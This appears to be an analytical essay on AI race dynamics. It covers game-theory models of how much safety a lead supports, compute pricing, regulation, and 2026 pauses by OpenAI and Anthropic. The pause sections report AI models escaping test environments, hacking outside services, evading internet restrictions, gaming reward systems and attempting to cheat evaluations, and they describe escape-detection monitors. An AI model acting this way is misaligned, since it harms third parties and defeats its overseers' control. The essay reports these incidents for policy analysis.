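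The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the other teams' precautions make no difference once they have lost.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the other team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

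### How much safety a lead supports

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, because it has to make up for the gap in capability. By going just below that level, the follower wins and has a chance of success of almost

s − Δ.

If the follower lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Undercutting the leader is therefore better for the follower if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to

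s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. It has no reason to choose a lower level, since that would only make a disaster more likely.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.4. The follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less to the follower than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it would get from the leader's success. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could win with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from the leader's success. With an enmity of 1, the leader can sustain only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

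| Lead Δ | Safety at e = 0.25 | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the safety level the leader can maintain, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can take every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

At an enmity of 1, this is equivalent to the simple test. The leader can give up exactly as much as it is ahead, because its rival would drop every precaution rather than lose. Against a less hostile rival, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. The simple test is therefore too strict when competitors would rather see the leader succeed than take a large risk themselves. But the model doesn't measure time, so nobody can convert a Δ of 0.2 into months.

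Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the winnings might also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to study one such promise, in which AI companies commit in advance to share extraordinary profits.

The result also depends on the developer with the higher score always winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which an advantage makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Greater uncertainty about the technology reduces the leader's chances, so the same lead gives less protection.

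### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random, with each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Cutting precautions can easily decide the race when µ is small, but skill and resources matter much more as µ grows. The table shows results from their formulas for some illustrative numbers, with an enmity of 0.5 throughout.

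| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 0.4 | 5 teams, µ = 0.4 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 82% | 89% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 73% | 87% | 12% | 27% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because the two most capable teams are then closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so at µ = 0.4 it falls from about 0.13 with two teams to 0.07 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

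Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams don't know their own capabilities, because none of them can tell whether cutting precautions would make the difference. If they know everyone's capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows that it has to take risks to stay in front. Secrecy might therefore make the race safer, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also make trust harder to build, and teams may need trust to reach an agreement.

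### When cheaper computing power makes AI riskier

A team in this model trades speed for safety directly. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) instead modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. They wanted to know what would happen if a government, cloud provider or someone else changed the price of computing power.

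Let X_p be the computing power a developer uses for performance and X_s the amount it uses for safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how well the results scale with computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Jensen and colleagues call a high θ a large safety tax. They think θ could be low or even negative for products like self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe.

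A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so even a weak developer has some chance. Its safety level gives the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so a level of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses.

If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when

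θ > α/β,

and less likely when θ is below α/β. To see why, suppose that a developer buys c times as much computing power for both purposes. Its safety level changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1. With four times the computing power and θ at 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 improve to about 5.7 to 1, so the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 85%. With θ at 1.5, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, and the chance falls to 74%.

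The developer has better safety equipment in both cases. But if θ is high, its system's dangers have grown faster than the developer's ability to deal with them. In that case, more expensive computing power would make everyone safer, because it would slow performance more than safety. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for the kind of AI that could cause a catastrophe, so we can't tell from their model whether today's falling computing prices are good or bad for safety.

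### Why a richer developer need not be a safer one

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when teams know each other's capabilities, any increase in the leader's advantage allows more safety until precautions are complete. But Jensen and colleagues found that a small advantage can reduce safety. If one of two equal developers gets slightly cheaper computing power, it may put much of the gain into performance, and its competitor may cut precautions to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, warns that safety can be especially low when one developer has only a slight edge.

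A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. The other developers effectively can no longer compete, so the favored one can win easily and use its cheap computing power for safety. As the price of that computing power approaches zero, the chance of a disaster does too. This result assumes that the reward for winning is the same however powerful the AI is. If a developer also wants more powerful AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, it may keep putting the extra computing power into performance.

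The models give different results for small advantages partly because their assumptions about the losers differ. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that can't win is harmless. In the main version of the compute model, a developer that has fallen behind still buys some performance and has a chance of winning. It can cause a disaster even if it loses, and the leader's own precautions don't protect anyone from that.

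Helping the most careful developer can backfire for the same reason. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* simulates a race between two developers, one of which fears disaster more. If one of them must pay a higher price, the outcome is safer when the careful developer pays it. The post's tentative explanation is that a careless developer at a disadvantage sacrifices more safety to catch up, while a careful one mostly keeps its precautions. However, Jensen and colleagues found that helping the careful developer is better when only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety takes almost no effort.

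Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters and checked that each result held. They didn't prove the results mathematically, so the findings deserve some caution. They recommend against relying on small subsidies, and in their summary they consider discounts for developers that pass a safety audit more promising than price changes alone.

### Leads that change during the race

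Developers in both models choose only once, so a leader can't slow down, watch what its rival does and then speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

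In one of the paper's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, the most that current safety knowledge can handle, and its rival has 0.10. Safety knowledge advances at half the full speed of capability development. If the leader slows to that pace while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the leader's expected discounted profits as a multiple of its current rate of profit. The last value follows from the paper's formulas.

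| What the companies do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows until they are level, then both race | 0.340 |
| The leader slows until they are level, then both stay at the safe pace | 0.370 |

In both cases where the leader slows down, it uses up its entire lead. Compared with racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off if the rival keeps going and about 7% better off if the rival then slows down too. The simple test can't distinguish these cases because it only checks whether the rival catches up. A leader might reasonably use its whole lead if it expects the rival to be cautious afterward, but none of it if it expects the race to continue.

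Whether a leader should expect racing or restraint from its rivals depends partly on the danger of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can't sustain a safe pace when the danger is low. When it is moderate, racing and restraint can both be stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When it is high, a leader gains from slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

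*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game, where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If the chance of disaster from unsafe play is about 51% or lower, both players are unsafe. Between 51% and 92%, either both are safe or both are unsafe, and above 92% both are safe. These percentages depend on the game's invented payoffs, so they aren't thresholds for real companies.

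Whether openness reduces risk also depends on whether companies can respond to each other's choices. Suppose a company can hide its newest models for six months, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as capabilities can. If the company secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe pace, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about internal models makes restraint easier to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the same openness usually increases the risk, because teams can use what they learn to decide when to cut corners but can't reward each other for being careful.

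Openness can still cause problems when companies don't trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops development can't restart, and each company suspects that its rival might never stop. If a company can detect fairly quickly that its rival has stopped, it may wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

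### Safety rules and methods that rivals share

A regulator could prevent a follower from dropping all its precautions. Suppose that the law requires a safety level of at least m in the two-team version of *Racing to the Precipice*, and that everyone obeys it. The follower can't overtake a leader whose safety level is m + Δ or less, because it would have to break the law to do so. The leader can therefore sustain whichever is larger of

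m + Δ and Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a legal minimum of 0.5 lets the leader raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.7. A weak rule may have no effect. If the enmity is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.1, the leader can still sustain only 0.4, the same as without the rule.

Requiring more safety work may also reduce risk much less than limiting speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Capping the computing power every company may use for capability research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting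 its speed, would reduce the chance only to about 54%.

These figures are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. But the calculation shows how a leader's restraint can achieve little. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the danger remains.

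Cheaper safety methods are another way to change what the leader can afford. Suppose that a new method reduces the cost of precautions, so that a team's score is c − ks, where k is less than 1. If both teams use it, the leader can sustain a safety level of

Δ/(k × e).

Halving the alignment tax helps as much as doubling the lead, as it does with a simple delay. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, halving the tax raises what the leader can sustain from 0.4 to 0.8.

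The leader could do even better by keeping the method secret. If it took complete precautions, its score would fall by only 0.5. The follower, still using the old method, would have to lower its safety level below 0.3 to overtake the leader. It would rather accept the leader's success, which is worth 0.5 to the follower. This argument for secrecy works only because losing teams in this model are harmless. If a losing developer can still cause a disaster, sharing the method may prevent one that the leader's own precautions can't.

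### When rivals depend on the leader's progress

A follower may also make much of its progress by copying the leader. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap considers a case in which American companies coordinate with one another but have poor security, and China advances mainly by using their leaked models and algorithms. If the American companies slow down, China has less to copy and slows down too. Greenblatt and Larsen think an early slowdown would then be "basically free".

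Let v be the share of the rival's progress that depends on new work by the leader. If the leader pauses for D months, its rival makes only D(1 − v) months of progress, so the leader stays in front if

D × (1 − v) ≤ L.

With a six-month lead, the leader can pause for six months before a fully independent rival catches up. It can pause for a year if half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, and for five years if nine-tenths does. A rival that has already stolen the leader's newest model can still catch up during the pause, but must then make any further progress by itself.

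Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies in this position might advance only as fast as China would by default. They might never stop completely, but they would have more time for safety work before handing off to AI. They could also match China's pace until their systems were capable enough for the handoff, then pause for as long as their lead lasted.

A leader whose work leaks to rivals loses little by slowing down, because the leaks were already keeping it from getting much further ahead. Poor security is still not an advantage, because a rival with a stolen model can remove its safeguards, and closing the leaks would slow the rival down whether or not the leader paused.

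Gan describes a more extreme case in which every company immediately publishes all its capability research. No company can get ahead, so there is no prize for being fast, and each company's research increases the danger from everyone's AI. In the model, the companies then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, so the effect would be weaker for them.

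The leader also has to be right about how much its rival depends on it. A follower that copied because it was convenient may have capable researchers of its own, and a pause gives it a reason to use them. Domestic competitors can also limit how long the leader can pause. If the leader has a twelve-month lead over a country that relies on leaks but only a two-month lead over an independent domestic company that won't coordinate, it can pause for just two months before that company catches up.

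## How long leads last and what developers have paid so far

Companies don't publish the size of their leads, but test scores give a rough idea of how long recent ones have lasted. Several developers paused some of their training in 2026, which gives early evidence of the delays they will accept.

### Records and the companies that set them

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models held the record, for a median of about seven weeks.

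That figure makes leads look very short because it counts models rather than companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but in many of those cases OpenAI had only beaten its own record, as it did three times between December 2025 and June 2026. When the records are grouped by developer, the lead changed only five times after June 2024.

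| Developer | Period with the highest score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 20 to September 12, 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 to March 25, 2025 | 194 days |
| Google DeepMind | March 25 to April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI | April 16 to November 18, 2025 | 216 days |
| Google DeepMind | November 18 to December 11, 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 to at least mid-June 2026 | At least 187 days |

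The completed periods lasted from about three weeks to seven months. These lengths were calculated from release dates and are not a published Epoch finding.

Even so, they overstate how much time the leader had to spare. A company that releases a better model every two months can stay on top for seven months while its rival is never more than three months behind. The test D ≤ L depends on how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. Epoch's scores also allow a rough estimate of that time, based on how many days passed before another company's model beat a particular leading model.

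| Leading model | First rival model with a higher score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | 84 days |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 days |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |

On this measure, none of the leads in the table was longer than about three and a half months, though six months is well within the range Greenblatt considered. OpenAI had a lead of nearly a year with GPT-4, but far fewer companies were building such models then.

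National leads have been longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind. Individual models can be further behind. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had scored seven months earlier.

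The latest estimate comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He has an interest in how people see the race, but his figures are close to Epoch's.

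### How far to trust the scores

Epoch counts any increase as a new record, however small. The highest score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, so one point equals about 25 days of progress. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat the existing record. OpenAI's scored 155.85 and Anthropic's 155.55, a gap of about eight days' progress. If OpenAI had released its model a week later, Anthropic would have held the record for that week, and the table would show OpenAI's long period at the top as two shorter ones.

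Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, which can change which model was ahead. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, a range equal to almost ten months of progress. The uncertainty about the gap between two models is probably smaller, since much of the error may affect both scores in the same way, but an apparent lead of a few weeks could easily be due to measurement error.

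The scores also depend on what companies choose to release. Anthropic was already training Mythos Preview in February 2026, when OpenAI held the public record, and Epoch lists an early version of that model without a score. If that early version was better than OpenAI's best unreleased model, Anthropic had the better technology despite trailing on the index. A company that holds back a finished model for more safety testing will look slower than it is.

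A company can also lead in one field and trail in another. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Meta's best model third. Someone worried about cyberattacks would care more about Astra's hacking skills than its overall rank. For a company that plans to hand its research over to AI, the most important lead may be in AI research, and a broad average can hide that lead.

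### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

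A second warning was OpenAI's early evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing the release of one of its models over such concerns.

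OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so the pause was much narrower than the one in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap.

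OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company didn't say when the hold began, so it lasted at least ten days. At the start of September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which made it much broader than the August pause. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but didn't set a date. KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra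 in the same period.

It is hard to tell how much the August pause improved safety. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running projects, so most of it may have come from work that began well before the pause.

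Some of the slowdown will continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the company had a fixed number of chips and had to monitor everything, it could do only 83% as much work (1/1.2). At that rate it would lose two weeks of progress in less than three months, and over a year it would lose four times as much as it did in the August pause. The actual loss is presumably smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way, and the slowdown wouldn't hurt OpenAI's position if rivals had to monitor their work too.

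### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests, and on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then stopped using its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice) for "several weeks" while it built a monitor to detect escape attempts. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some environments still needed human review.

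Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, called Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Anthropic had already made less visible sacrifices that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to trick its reward system. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. None of this shows up as a pause in training, though it must have taken a lot of staff time.

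The longest delay with a stated length came in November. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular security incident had led to the decision. In that respect, the delay was closer to a deliberate use of a lead than the summer pauses, which were partly emergency repairs.

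Six weeks without pretraining may delay Anthropic's progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is presumably short mainly because the company's researchers keep working and can start the later run with better methods.

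Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's model predicts a larger effect from this. If the company keeps up the practice throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

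In the test D ≤ L, D should therefore be the delay in reaching the next level of capability, which can be much shorter or longer than the pause. If Lifland is roughly right, the November delay used up very little of any lead Anthropic had. It also gave safety researchers little extra time before dangerous systems arrive, although they could still make the next model safer.

### Whether anyone lost ground

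No company has demonstrably lost its position because of one of these pauses. A two-week pause that stopped all progress would lower a company's score on Epoch's index by about 0.6 points, and a six-week pause would lower it by about 1.7. Both drops are far smaller than the confidence intervals. Because the available measures couldn't detect losses this small, the lack of a visible effect is only weak evidence that the pauses didn't set companies back.

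The two companies also paused at about the same time. When OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two might end up on different release schedules, since Anthropic had just insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. If each lost two weeks, neither gained on the other, and only companies that hadn't paused could have moved closer. Artificial Analysis still ranked the two first and second in September.

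The summer's events don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares when it went public on November 19, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay. But it announced the six-week delay eleven days later, so the sale isn't evidence of how investors would react to the delay.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he didn't say how much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the short term, but thought that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

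### The prices beside the leads

Developers' pauses so far have been short compared with the time that people who have thought about alignment expect it to need. The table compares both with the leads that individual companies have recently had, which were up to about three and a half months, and with the average American lead over China, which is seven months. American companies could use the lead over China only if they all slowed down together. Yudkowsky's minimum for alignment is half the time that a project that cuts corners would take, or two years, whichever is less.

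| Delay | Length | Could one company's lead cover it? | Could the US lead over China cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | Usually | Yes |
| OpenAI's September pause | No end date set | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yudkowsky's minimum, six-month project | 3 months | Only the longest leads | Yes |
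| Yudkowsky's minimum, one-year project | 6 months | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's minimum, project of four years or more | 2 years | No | No |
| Greenblatt's budget for a leading company | 2 to 9 months | Only the low end | Up to 7 months |
| Amodei's extra time | 1 to 2 years | No | No |
| Lifland's slowdown | Many years | No | No |

The pauses are counted here at their full length, although they may have delayed progress by less. Greenblatt's two to nine months is the lead he assumes, not an estimate of how much time alignment needs. Recent leads suggest that a company should plan for the lower part of his range.

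Anthropic also may not have had a lead. It was level with OpenAI or slightly behind it on Epoch's scores in June, and slightly ahead on another index in September. If it had no lead in November, the simple test would have ruled out even a two-week delay, yet it accepted a delay of at least six weeks. Companies can evidently tolerate falling a little behind, at least when they expect to catch up.

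### Why Amodei turned to coordination

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should make their models more capable at a slower pace, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

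In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for this research. He believes that if developers had "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

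A year is more than three times as long as any recent lead in Epoch's data. A company that delayed for a year on its own would probably fall behind within a few months. Amodei therefore proposed three steps, only the first of which Anthropic committed to taking alone.

The first is to let independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. This takes up little of a lead and makes later agreements possible, because competitors could believe one another's promises. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as agreeing on the need to "pace the frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to allow such evaluators inside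 OpenAI.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a cap on how fast AI advances. The American lead over China, rather than any one company's lead, would then limit how long they could take. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

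Seven months is still less than a year, so the third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei would combine it with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft, both of which should slow China down. A 12-month pause fits within a seven-month lead only if China slows to 58% of its usual pace or less, so that it makes no more than seven months of progress during the pause. For a two-year pause, China would have to slow to 29%. Chip restrictions might plausibly slow China to 58%, but 29% looks much harder to reach without an agreement.

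His November essay proposed a law for the second step that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. In Lifland's model, such a wait, in force from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. No company would have to give up its lead, because all of them would wait, but the time gained would still be well short of a year.

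Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time alignment needs. He doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, and expects it to take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an agreement to slow down together. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

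Neither government welcomed the September proposal. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold back China's AI. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November. The hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI.
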